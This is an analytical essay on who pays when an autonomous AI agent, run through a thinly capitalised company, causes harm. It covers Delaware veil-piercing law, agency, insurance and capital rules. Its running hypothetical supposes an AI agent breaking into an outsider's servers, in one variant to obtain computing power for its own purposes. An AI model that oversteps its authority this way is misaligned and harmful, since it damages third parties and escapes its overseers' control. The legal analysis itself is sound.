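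Keating's approach would help the outsider more than Fuld's, since $2 million is not much for an agent that can run code anywhere on the internet. But the California rule also requires the owner to take an active part. A deployer that leaves every decision to its agent could argue that it took none, and this argument gets stronger as the agent becomes more autonomous.

Fuld's deference to the legislature might matter in Delaware, where the secretary of state would set a minimum capital for AICs. Owners could argue that this minimum, like the $10,000 policy, shows that the state has already decided how much is enough. The draft makes that argument harder because it separately requires sufficient capital for the company's kind of business.

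### How strict Delaware courts are

Delaware's veil-piercing law would govern the deployer's LLC because the company was formed in Delaware. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Verdantus Advisors, LLC v. Parker Infrastructure Partners, LLC* (2022), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick called veil piercing "a tough thing to plead and a tougher thing to get". Delaware judges ask whether the company had adequate capital, was solvent, and observed corporate formalities, and whether its dominant owner siphoned off money or used it as a façade. They have also required an overall element of injustice or unfairness.

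The claimants in that case wanted the sole owner of a consulting company to pay their legal fees. They alleged that he had observed few formalities and that the company kept no reserves. McCormick answered that most single-member LLCs observe few formalities, and that nobody had alleged that the owner took money out to defeat a future judgment. She contrasted an earlier case in which a company sold warranties on its workmanship while its owner made sure it never had money to honour them, and the court made the owner pay.

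Control by a parent company is also not enough for a court to disregard a subsidiary's separate legal status. The treatise *Delaware Corporation Law and Practice* describes *Pauley Petroleum*, a case in which the court accepted that a parent controlled its wholly owned Mexican subsidiary, but found no fraud or misuse of the corporate form and treated the subsidiary as fully independent. As Widener Law's *On My Mind* points out, a parent always has control, so Delaware judges look instead for fraud, illegality or injustice.

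The deployer's LLC would probably survive this test. It had $2 million, was solvent until the break-in, and ran a real price-comparison business. An AI manager could also keep flawless minutes and separate accounts at almost no cost, giving the company all the formalities a judge might look for. The outsider's best hope would be evidence of siphoning, which the company's own records would contain if the agent sent each week's profits to the deployer and left just enough to pay suppliers.

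If the AI system itself were the legal person, courts might have nobody to reach by piercing the corporate veil, because an AI system has no shareholders. Chesterman warns that engineers and developers would take the shareholders' place, programming autonomy into a system and then disclaiming control of it. A personhood statute would have to specify who counts as an owner for this purpose, or courts would have to extend a doctrine about shareholders to the system's supplier.

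### A parent company's own acts

An outsider does not need to pierce the corporate veil if the deployer itself did something wrong. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a unanimous US Supreme Court distinguished a parent company's liability for its own acts from its liability for a subsidiary's acts. A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, had polluted the soil and groundwater for years. From 1965 to 1972 it belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, which later changed its name to Bestfoods. The subsidiary no longer existed when the federal government sued in 1989, and the clean-up was expected to cost tens of millions of dollars.

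The government relied on a statute that charges clean-up costs to anyone who operates a polluting facility. The Court held that CPC did not owe its subsidiary's share unless a court could pierce the veil, but that CPC would owe clean-up costs in its own right if it had operated the facility. The trial judge had asked whether CPC controlled the subsidiary, when the relevant question was whether CPC operated the facility.

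That question is hard to answer when the same people work for both companies. Courts presume that a director who sits on both boards acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The presumption weakens if the act plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent. A parent may also monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. The Court was more interested in G.R.D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director, who held no position at the subsidiary but had issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether his work went beyond normal oversight.

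In the $40 million example, the agent and the computers it runs on correspond to the chemical plant. An engineer who works only for the deployer and sets the agent's permissions is in a similar position to Williams. A deployer that only reads monthly accounts and approves the budget looks like an ordinary parent company. The outsider would still have to prove carelessness, because no statute makes the operator of an AI agent liable without it, whereas the pollution statute does so for the operator of a plant.

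The presumption about shared directors works less well for software. Suppose the deployer runs one copy of the model at its headquarters and another as manager of the LLC, and the headquarters copy tells the LLC's copy to collect prices faster. A court would have to decide which company the instruction came from. Logs showing whose account the headquarters copy was using and whose instructions it was following would be better evidence than the fact that both companies use the same model. If the LLC's copy gathered data that was useless to the LLC but valuable to the deployer's other businesses, that would suggest it was working for the deployer.

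### The AI as its owner's agent

Under vicarious liability, an injured outsider would not have to prove that any of the deployer's people were careless. The LLC can be the deployer's legal agent because it is a legal person, which the AI today is not. Judge Fuld wrote in *Walkovszky* that anyone who uses control of a company to further their own business rather than the company's is liable for the company's acts, as an employer is for an employee's.

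The answer might therefore depend on what the LLC does with its purchases. An LLC that buys parts for the deployer's factories and charges nothing for the service is doing the deployer's business. If it instead resells what it buys on its own account and keeps the profits, it has its own business, and the deployer looks more like an investor.

A personhood statute would make the AI itself eligible to be a legal agent. An AI that places binding orders for its deployer would fit the definition of agency that Desai and Riedl quote, under which an agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations. If an outsider sued the deployer over harm the AI caused, the deployer could argue that the AI was an independent contractor, since employers are vicariously liable for employees but generally not for contractors who choose their own methods. A business that sets a goal and leaves the method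 to its AI resembles a customer hiring a contractor. But courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work, and the outsider would argue that running an unsupervised agent on the internet is unusually dangerous.

If the deployer argued that the break-in was outside the AI's job, a court would probably ask whether the AI was trying, at least in part, to serve the deployer. An agent that broke into a server to get prices was pursuing its assigned task, but one that broke in to obtain computing power for its own purposes would be more like the driver who borrows the van for the weekend.

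The developer is harder to describe as a principal, because the orders the agent places do not bind the developer and the agent is not doing the developer's business. That would change if the developer used the agent to trade on its own behalf.

### Retraining, updates and the off switch

A developer often has more power over a model than any employer has over an employee. It can retrain the model, change how it responds to a blocked web page, or stop supplying it. Agency law considers the right to control as well as its actual use, so the outsider could argue that these powers make the developer a principal even if it never exercised them over this agent.

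That argument leaves out the other requirement of agency, that the agent act on the principal's behalf. A landlord can evict a shopkeeper and forbid certain uses of the building, but the shopkeeper does not work for the landlord. Similarly, a developer that can switch off a model can end the deployer's business, but that power gives the developer no say in which suppliers the AI agent approaches.

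*Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, an older taxi case discussed in *Walkovszky*, is more helpful to the outsider. Terminal held no stock in the companies that owned the cabs, but it inspected, repaired and dispatched the cabs, which carried its name, and a New York court held it liable for an accident. A developer that hosts an agent, maintains it, brands it and assigns its tasks would be doing much the same. The comparison is limited because mostly the same people owned Terminal and the cab companies, whereas the developer and the deployer in the example have different owners.

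*Bestfoods* suggests a way to tell these cases apart. Sending every customer the same update is closer to setting general policy, while adjusting one customer's agent so that it keeps trying when a supplier's site refuses access is closer to operating that agent. Even where the developer's powers don't make it a principal, they can help prove negligence. A jury might hold it against the developer, for example, that it saw the break-in begin and did not stop it when a single command would have done so.

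### Whether one model makes many companies one enterprise

Enterprise liability treats several companies as one business, so a victim of one can collect from all of them. It does not make the people who own them liable. In *Walkovszky*, Judge Fuld distinguished enterprise liability from veil piercing and accepted that Carlton's ten companies might be liable for each other's debts even if Carlton was not. That would have given Walkovszky a claim on twenty cabs instead of two, although the cabs were apparently mortgaged.

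Suppose the deployer had split its purchasing among twenty LLCs, each with $2 million and its own copy of the agent. If they shared staff, bank accounts and supplier data, the outsider could argue that they were one enterprise with $40 million, enough to cover the whole loss. A New York court might well be open to that argument, but Delaware judges would be harder to persuade because they want to see fraud or injustice.

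Using the same AI model would add little to the argument that separate businesses are a single enterprise. Thousands of unrelated businesses may run copies of one model, just as thousands of restaurants use the same brand of card reader. They have no common owner, don't pool their money, and never chose to share each other's risks. If a fault in the model makes all the copies dangerous, the sensible defendant is the developer, and an injured outsider can sue it for negligence without treating its customers as a single enterprise.

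### Crimes that require intent

American companies can be guilty of crimes that require knowledge or intent, based on what their employees knew or intended. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had granted, reasoning that the intentions of employees acting within their authority could count as the company's.

The law is less clear when no single employee has the necessary state of mind. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to establish intent by combining what employees knew, because people who each know one harmless fact have not jointly decided to commit a crime.

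An AI agent makes that situation more likely. Perhaps nobody at the deployer knew about the outsider's servers, let alone meant to break into them. Under ordinary law, the company would then probably not be guilty of a crime that requires intent. It could be guilty if an employee told the agent to get in by any means, or deliberately avoided learning what it was doing, because a human would then have the guilty mind and the software would be a tool.

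The Delaware draft's presumption that an AIC's agent intended its acts helps in a civil suit, but a prosecutor probably could not rely on it. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has barred instructions that tell a criminal jury to presume intent unless the defendant disproves it. A legislature could avoid the problem by making it an offence to fail to supervise an AI agent, regardless of what the agent intended.

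If a personhood statute let an AI have intentions in the legal sense, ordinary corporate criminal law might attribute those intentions to the company that deployed it. The company could then be convicted although none of its people had done anything wrong. In that case, personhood would increase the company's criminal exposure, even if the same statute protected it from paying damages.

### What the Delaware draft would close

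The table compares how the outsider could reach the deployer's money if the agent's company is an ordinary Delaware LLC and if it is an AIC with adequate capital.

| Route | Ordinary LLC | AIC with adequate capital |
|---|---|---|
| The company was a mere instrument of the deployer | Possible, but the outsider must also show injustice | Closed if this is the only ground |
| The company acted as the deployer's legal agent | Possible if it was doing the deployer's business | Closed if this is the only ground |
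| The deployer used the company for fraud | Open | Open |
| The deployer was itself careless | Open | Open |
| The deployer's other companies form one enterprise with it | Uncertain | Uncertain, because the draft does not mention sister companies |

Section 81-301 of the Delaware General Assembly draft makes the AI, as manager, an agent of the AIC. The outsider could therefore attribute the break-in to the AIC but would struggle to argue that the AI was also the deployer's agent. Because section 81-303 uses the word "solely", an outsider who proved siphoning and injustice could still argue that its case did not rest only on the AIC having been an instrument.

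The draft is fairly strict about siphoning. An AIC may not pay its member anything that would leave the AIC without adequate capital, and a member that knowingly accepts such a payment must return the excess. But the money would go back to the AIC, and the deployer could keep profits it took while the AIC still had adequate capital.

A deployer could also set up several AICs, but it would need a separate application for each innovation it wanted to test, and one AIC could not own another. Unlike a state office that registers ordinary LLCs, the committee would therefore have a chance to notice a fleet like Carlton's.

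### Whether veil piercing is safeguard enough

Supporters of AI-run companies can argue that these companies need no special rules because courts already deal with owners who abuse the corporate form. Chesterman, who opposes personhood for AI at present, would accept corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the AIC draft's main author, drew a comparison with ordinary LLCs in Spotlight Delaware. That comparison is slightly too favourable to the draft, since an ordinary LLC's owner has no statutory defence to the agency and instrument arguments, but Delaware courts would seldom accept those arguments against a well-funded company anyway.

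Estimates of how often veil-piercing claims succeed differ between studies. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, studied 2,908 cases decided between 1658 and 2006. Claimants succeeded in 48.51 per cent of them, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' page *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, which also reports that a study by John Matheson found a rate of 31.86 per cent in cases from 1990 to 2008.

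Researchers have also disagreed about whether courts pierce the veil more often in tort cases, such as accidents, than in contract cases. In 1991 Robert Thompson, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, called piercing the most litigated issue in corporate law and among the least understood. He found that courts pierced less often in tort cases, which surprised scholars because lenders, unlike accident victims, can demand a guarantee. Oh counted fraud separately and found the reverse, with success rates of 52.94 per cent in tort and 45.90 per cent in contract. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) examined 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 and found no significant long-term decline in piercing.

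These rates cover only disputes that reached a decision, so they are not the chance that a random victim would recover. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* found a decision on piercing in only 152 of the first 488 cases it examined. It left out cases in which a judge merely refused to dismiss the claim, some of which the parties presumably settled. The rates also omit victims who got legal advice and gave up.

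The outsider's chance of piercing the LLC's veil is probably well below half. Its tort claim helps a little, on Oh's figures, but Oh also found that fraud claims succeed most often and that individual owners are at greater risk than corporate groups. The deployer is a company that deceived nobody, and Delaware is strict about veil piercing. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* reports that courts pierce the veil of small businesses much more often, but this would help the outsider only if one or two people owned the LLC.

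The best recent defence of the doctrine is Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (2025). He examined more than 300 decisions in which courts had pierced the veil, and concluded that in about three-quarters of them the judge could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off assets. This is good evidence that courts do not usually pierce at random. But the finding does not cover victims who lost, and it suggests that the doctrine mainly catches misconduct that the deployer in the example can easily avoid. The doctrine works least well when an honest owner runs a dangerous agent through a thinly funded company.

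Even a successful claim can take years. When the Court of Appeals ruled, four years after Walkovszky was injured, the parties were still arguing about what he had to include in his complaint. In *Bestfoods*, the government sued in 1989, the trial on liability took 15 days in 1991, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in 1998. The outsider, with $40 million at stake, could pay lawyers for that long, but a shop that lost $40,000 could not.

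The rules for veil piercing also vary between states. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a judge who dismissed a veil-piercing claim under Texas's statute but let a fraud claim continue. A deployer can read such decisions before choosing where to form its company, while someone outside the company has no say in that choice. Compulsory insurance would protect people from accidents more dependably, and courts could keep veil piercing for owners who cheat.

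### Indemnities and insolvency

A judgment decides who owes the outsider, but a contract may then shift the loss to someone else. A developer might require its customers to indemnify it, which means covering its liability, for claims arising from their use of the model. The outsider never signed that contract, so it could still collect $40 million from a careless developer, which would then claim the money from its customer.

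That promise is worth little if the customer is the deployer's $2 million LLC. A cautious developer would therefore ask the deployer itself to guarantee it. If the deployer agrees, it ends up paying the $40 million that its LLC was supposed to protect it from. The developer can insist on this because it negotiates before supplying the model. (Courts usually want very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own carelessness.)

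In *Bestfoods*, Michigan's environmental agency had found the Muskegon site littered with leaking drums and wanted a buyer that would help clean it up. To get one, it agreed to cover various expenses of the buyer, a subsidiary of Aerojet. A state appeals court later held that the agency had to indemnify Aerojet and its subsidiaries for any liability under the federal clean-up law, so the public could have ended up paying for a judgment against a private company.

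If the LLC becomes insolvent, part of the loss falls back on victims. Creditors without collateral normally share what is left in proportion to what each is owed. If the LLC has $2 million and owes $40 million to the outsider and $10 million to suppliers, each creditor gets four cents on the dollar, so the outsider receives $1.6 million. The outsider may get even less if the deployer funded the LLC with a loan. Suppose $1.9 million of the $2 million was a loan secured on everything the LLC owned. The deployer would be repaid first, leaving $100,000 for everyone else, unless a court treated the loan as an investment or ranked it behind other debts.

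Delaware's initial capital requirement for AICs limits this tactic, but the member can still lend the AIC more money later. When the AIC closes down, the member can collect on those loans alongside the other creditors, in order of priority.

If the deployer went bankrupt, it would automatically cease to be a member of the AIC, which would dissolve the AIC. Any duty to add capital would survive, but the outsider would be enforcing it against a deployer that could no longer pay its debts in full.

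The outsider might also gain if the AIC went bankrupt. Under section 81-405, the member owes the AIC a duty of care, so an AIC ruined by a carelessly chosen agent might have a claim against the deployer. Normally only the member can sue in the AIC's name, and here the member is the deployer, which would not sue itself. But a bankruptcy trustee could bring the claim, because the trustee takes over a company's legal claims for the benefit of its creditors. The deployer's lawyers could guard against this in the operating agreement. The draft bars that agreement from excusing bad faith, intentional misconduct or willful violations of law, but does not mention ordinary carelessness.

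If a deployer has moved its money into subsidiaries, a creditor in Delaware may be able to use reverse veil piercing, which reaches a company's subsidiaries rather than its owners. Justia's *Manichaean Capital, LLC v. Exela Technologies, Inc* summarises a case in which the Court of Chancery let former stockholders with an unpaid judgment against a holding company pursue a claim against its subsidiaries. The outsider could try the same, but would first have to win a negligence judgment against the deployer and then bring a further claim to reach the money.

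## What limited liability does to spending on safety

The rules on who pays after an accident also affect how much a company spends to prevent one. If the deployer in the $40 million example knows that its agent's company can lose only $2 million, it has less reason to pay for precautions. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observes that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage just like one that does $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

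### A $1 million precaution

In Shavell's model, a company takes precautions that cost it x and lower p(x), the chance of an accident that does harm h. Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the expected harm, p(x)h, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a company with assets of y can't pay more than y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x) · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company chooses the level of care that is best for society only if it could pay for all of the harm.

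Suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing the $40 million loss, and the deployer could cut that chance to 1 per cent by spending $1 million a year to test and confine it. (These figures are invented.) The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $1.6 million of expected harm a year, which is 4 per cent of $40 million. But it saves a company with $2 million at stake only $80,000 a year. A company will buy the precaution only if it has more than $25 million at stake, because 4 per cent of $25 million is the $1 million that the precaution costs.

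A company can lose its future profits as well as its current assets, so a successful business may be more careful than its bank balance suggests. This incentive is weaker for a company run by an AI agent if the owner can open another company the next day with a copy of the same agent.

Limited liability also encourages people to run agents that they shouldn't run. Without the precaution, the agent does $2 million of expected harm a year but costs its company only $100,000. If the agent earns $500,000 a year, the deployer will keep running it. Even with the precaution, the agent would cost society $1.4 million a year, so it would be better to switch it off. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

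These calculations assume strict liability, and the problem is milder under negligence. A court should regard the precaution as reasonable care, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. A company that bought it would then owe nothing even if the agent still broke into a server. Buying the precaution would therefore remove the company's entire 5 per cent chance of losing its assets. That would make it worth buying for any company with more than $20 million, which is still ten times what the agent's company has.

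The deployer also has a reason to be careful because it is liable for its own carelessness. Suppose the agent's company pays its $2 million whenever the agent does the damage, and the deployer owes the other $38 million only if it failed to buy the precaution and the outsider can prove that this was careless. On these numbers, the deployer will buy the precaution only if it thinks the outsider would have at least a 48 per cent chance of proving carelessness. A deployer that leaves most decisions to its agent may well think the chance is lower.

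These results are theoretical. Shavell assumes that companies know the odds of an accident, that an accident always does the same amount of harm, and that victims can do nothing to prevent it. He also treats care as effort rather than money. If a company pays for care out of its own assets, some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims, which makes care a little cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that this effect matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the threshold from $25 million to $24.75 million.

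The simple model also omits reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that market pressure does more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers. A price-comparison agent that ordered the wrong parts would soon lose business, but one that damaged a stranger's servers might not, so liability matters more for harm to strangers.

The model probably fits small AI companies best. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to start-ups that sell AI legal help. These start-ups often have little money compared with the damage bad advice could do. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service, though the outsider in the example never agreed to any terms.

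### Splitting one company into ten

An owner can create the same problem on purpose. Suppose a single company has $30 million and runs all of the deployer's purchasing. It buys the precaution, which saves it $1.2 million a year for $1 million. The owner then divides the business among ten companies with $3 million each. Each does a tenth of the purchasing, so it has a tenth of the chance of an accident and could buy the precaution for a tenth of the price. An accident at any of them would still cost an outsider $40 million.

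| | One company with $30m | Ten companies with $3m each |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss without the precaution | 5% | 0.5% each |
| Cost of the precaution | $1m | $100,000 each |
| What the precaution saves the company | $1.2m | $12,000 each |
| Does the company buy it? | Yes | No |
| Total expected harm per year | $400,000 | $2m |
| Part of that harm that victims bear | $100,000 | $1.85m |

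By splitting, the owner spends $1 million a year less on safety and expects to pay victims $150,000 a year instead of $300,000, a total saving of $1.15 million a year. Delaware would charge $1,000 a year for each AIC, so ten companies would cost $10,000 a year.

Splitting the business between two companies would have been enough to remove the financial incentive to take the precaution. With $15 million in assets each, the companies would together spend $500,000 on the precaution and save only $300,000 in expected liability. Each company needs more than $25 million in assets to make the precaution worthwhile, however small its share of the business, because a smaller share reduces its risk and its precaution costs in the same proportion.

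Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers this one of the main differences between AI entities and ordinary firms. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so a capital requirement for each entity becomes ineffective, and even entities that combine a few units of activity keep most of the liability shield. An agent can copy itself and do its own paperwork, whereas a human business that splits into ten may need ten managers and ten sets of accounts.

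In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman collected evidence that American firms were reorganising to avoid paying damages. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous work in subsidiaries. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, which found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. The study did not report how many of those firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, so it can't show how much of the growth came from companies moving dangerous work into separate firms.

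### One defect in many companies

Splitting would do less harm if the companies' accidents were unrelated. Suppose a hundred businesses each put $2 million into a company of their own, all run by the same model, and each company has a 5 per cent chance a year of doing $40 million of damage. If the accidents are independent, about five happen each year and do $200 million of damage, which an insurer could plan for. But if they all come from one flaw in the model, there will usually be many years with no damage and then $4 billion in a single year. The companies' combined capital of $200 million would cover 5 per cent of that.

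Zucca's second point is that a shared defect of this kind defeats the pooling of risk and makes the developer's incentives matter most, because no deployer can repair the model. If the developer could cut the chance that the flaw causes harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent $160 million of expected harm a year. The hundred companies would together save only $8 million of that, so they wouldn't pay the developer more than that for the repair. Outsiders, who have no contract with the developer or the companies, would save the other $152 million.

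Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The lender then has less reason to check whether the borrowers can pay. Investors with senior claims lose money only after those with junior claims have lost all of theirs. The developer is like the lender, and victims are like the senior investors, because they go unpaid only once the companies' capital has run out. Unlike investors, however, victims can't study the risk and demand a better price, because they don't know they are bearing it.

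Regulators commonly require whoever sets up a securitization to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. If the developer had to pay 5 per cent of what the companies could not, the repair would save it $7.6 million a year. Even with its customers' $8 million, it would not spend $50 million on a repair worth $160 million. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear all the harm its defects cause. Zucca notes that the 5 per cent rule has a different purpose, so the comparison shows only how far current practice is from the theoretical recommendation.

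### Whether limited liability should cover accidents

Limited liability can still be a good rule in general. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the classic economic case for it. If shareholders owed a company's debts, they would have to watch its managers closely. They would also have to track one another's wealth, since creditors would pursue the richest first. Limited liability lets people invest a little in many companies without monitoring any of them, which makes large businesses much easier to finance.

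This argument is weaker for Delaware's AIC, because its single member would have no other shareholders to monitor and could investigate the agent before appointing it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) nevertheless defends limited liability for corporations run by AI. It argues that the protection would encourage people to register their agents, and that existing exceptions make owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. It also argues that making the owner pay deters nothing where nobody could practicably have prevented the harm. This last argument leaves out Shavell's point about activity. A deployer that had no way to make the agent safer could still have decided not to run it, and would consider that decision more carefully if it had to pay for the damage. The paper does accept that experience might justify making owners pay more, up to unlimited liability.

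Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract debts, since lenders can protect themselves in advance. For torts, they would make each shareholder pay part of what the company could not pay, in proportion to its stake. A deployer that owned all of the agent's company would owe the outsider the missing $38 million, and one that owned a quarter would owe $9.5 million.

They put this forward cautiously, saying that its merits depend on facts that are hard to establish, but that the burden of proof now falls on those who defend limited liability. They answer the worry that investors would flee by noting that large publicly traded companies prospered under unlimited liability for long periods. Owners with little money could still avoid paying by going bankrupt.

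Defenders of the present rule argue that established companies seldom fail to compensate the people they injure. This is a fair point about large companies, which have assets and insurance, but it is less reassuring about companies that cost almost nothing to create and need no staff.

Suing every shareholder of a large company would be slow and expensive. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) instead proposes a federal statute that would impose liability for an entity's torts on the people who controlled it at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they held shares. This could reach a developer that ran a supposedly ownerless company through a licence, as might happen under Milei's plan. But the statute would require actual control, not just the ability to control, so a developer that could have switched off the deployer's agent but never gave it an instruction would probably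 not be liable under it.

Hansmann and Kraakman mention another possibility that fits developers better. If a thinly funded trucking company spills toxic chemicals, the law can make their producer liable, since the producer has money and can choose its truckers with care. A developer can likewise choose its customers, and it can refuse to supply a business that has put its AI agent in a company with almost no assets.

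### Making companies buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would leave limited liability in place and still give the agent's company a reason to be careful. If the law required $40 million of cover and made the company strictly liable, an insurer that just breaks even would charge $2 million a year without the precaution and $400,000 with it. The company would take the precaution, because spending $1 million on it would save $1.6 million in premiums. It would also stop running the agent unless the agent earned at least $1.4 million a year, the combined cost of the precaution and the lower premium. Society would want the company to make both choices.

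The company wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because 95 per cent of the premium would cover damage above $2 million, which the company would never have to pay for.

Compulsory insurance works as a remedy only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the company takes the precaution, so a fully covered company gains nothing by taking it. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful than they would be without it. In the example, a company with $30 million would buy the precaution if it had no insurance, but not if a policy covered the whole loss.

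An insurer could learn a lot about an AI agent by testing it and reading its logs, probably more than a car insurer learns about a driver. But the test results could go out of date within weeks if the developer updates the model or the deployer gives the agent new permissions. The insurer would need continuing access, or a right to reprice the policy after each change.

There is good evidence from the oil and gas industry that an insurance requirement can work. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. The American Economic Association describes it as a 2001 law that required firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, at premiums that reflected their finances and safety records. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their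 output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Shavell's model predicts these results, but insurers had long experience with oil wells and have very little with AI agents.

Delaware's draft might make any liability insurance that an AIC bought less useful. Such insurance covers accidents and generally excludes harm that the policyholder intended. The draft presumes that an AIC's agent intended what it did, so an insurer could cite that presumption to refuse payment. A legislature that wanted both to keep the presumption and to require insurance would have to specify that the presumption does not affect coverage.

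### What insurers will cover

Trout thought in late 2025 that existing insurance policies probably covered most small AI accidents, because many didn't mention AI and courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer who wrote it. But Trout considered the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays on any one claim.

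Since then, American insurers have prepared to exclude smaller AI losses too. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no state filings of these exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

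The broadest form excludes any claim for bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury that arises out of generative AI. A builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job might therefore lose cover for a later claim on that job. When insurers removed cyber risks from standard policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes reports that no product approved by state regulators yet covers the excluded AI risks.

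A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not automatically add it to every policy. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says nobody yet knows how broad each insurer's exclusions will be. How widely insurers use the exclusions may become clear only as businesses renew their policies.

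Many insurance policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputes over cyber and professional liability claims. The deployer in the example would probably rely on cyber and professional liability policies, because general liability insurance often excludes damage to data.

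*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in that view, but the American filings support it. In Britain, however, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers have begun to state expressly that they cover AI.

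If insurers refused to sell policies to small deployers, an insurance requirement might force many of them to stop using agents, at least for a while. Shavell's theory supports that result only where an agent's expected harm exceeds its benefits. But deployers would also have to stop using safe and useful agents if insurers had too little information to tell them from dangerous ones.

For developers, Trout expects the insurance market to fail at higher amounts. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost perhaps 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year, and that hardly any insurer would sell much more than $500 million. A broad requirement with low limits would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout prefers to require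 the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe-only cover. Ideally, these developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. This might make a model-wide disaster less likely, but it would do nothing about a deployer that keeps its agent in a $2 million company.

### Making companies hold more capital

A capital requirement works without an insurer, making a company careful by giving it more to lose and keeping money available to compensate victims. In the example, the company would buy the precaution only if the requirement exceeded $25 million, and the requirement would have to reach $40 million to cover the loss. A minimum of $1 million, such as Delaware's secretary of state might set, would have no effect.

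High capital requirements keep out businesses that ought to be allowed in. A company that could easily afford $400,000 a year for the expected harm might not have $40 million to set aside. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, makes the same objection to compulsory insurance as well. Trout notes that economists disagree about whether requiring capital or insurance is better. According to some theory, capital is better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, as in the example, and insurance is better when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be.

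Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that officials could set the right figure. They would need to know the possible losses for each kind of business and keep up with changes in technology, so they would tend to settle on a minimum that suits the smallest and safest firms. The $10,000 of insurance on each New York taxi was such a minimum. Delaware's more flexible capital test partly avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide what amount satisfies it.

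Minimum asset and insurance requirements have worked better when combined with wider liability. In the 1970s, many small American firms with little capital disposed of hazardous waste. A 1976 law imposed such requirements on them, and the 1980 clean-up law at issue in *Bestfoods* let courts hold parent companies and customers liable in some cases. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the industry then consolidated into fewer, larger and better-funded firms, although some kept using subsidiaries.

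More sophisticated capital rules can also miss the worst risks. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5 per cent standard. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of doing $4 billion of damage, and nothing else can go wrong. Because that is rarer than one year in 200, the standard would require no capital for it. A developer that halved the chance would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year, but its capital requirement would stay at zero. Zucca therefore argues that such standards can give developers almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

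Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with efficient care on three conditions. The law would have to add together the liabilities of entities under common control, so that an owner gained nothing by splitting a business among them. Developers would have to be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

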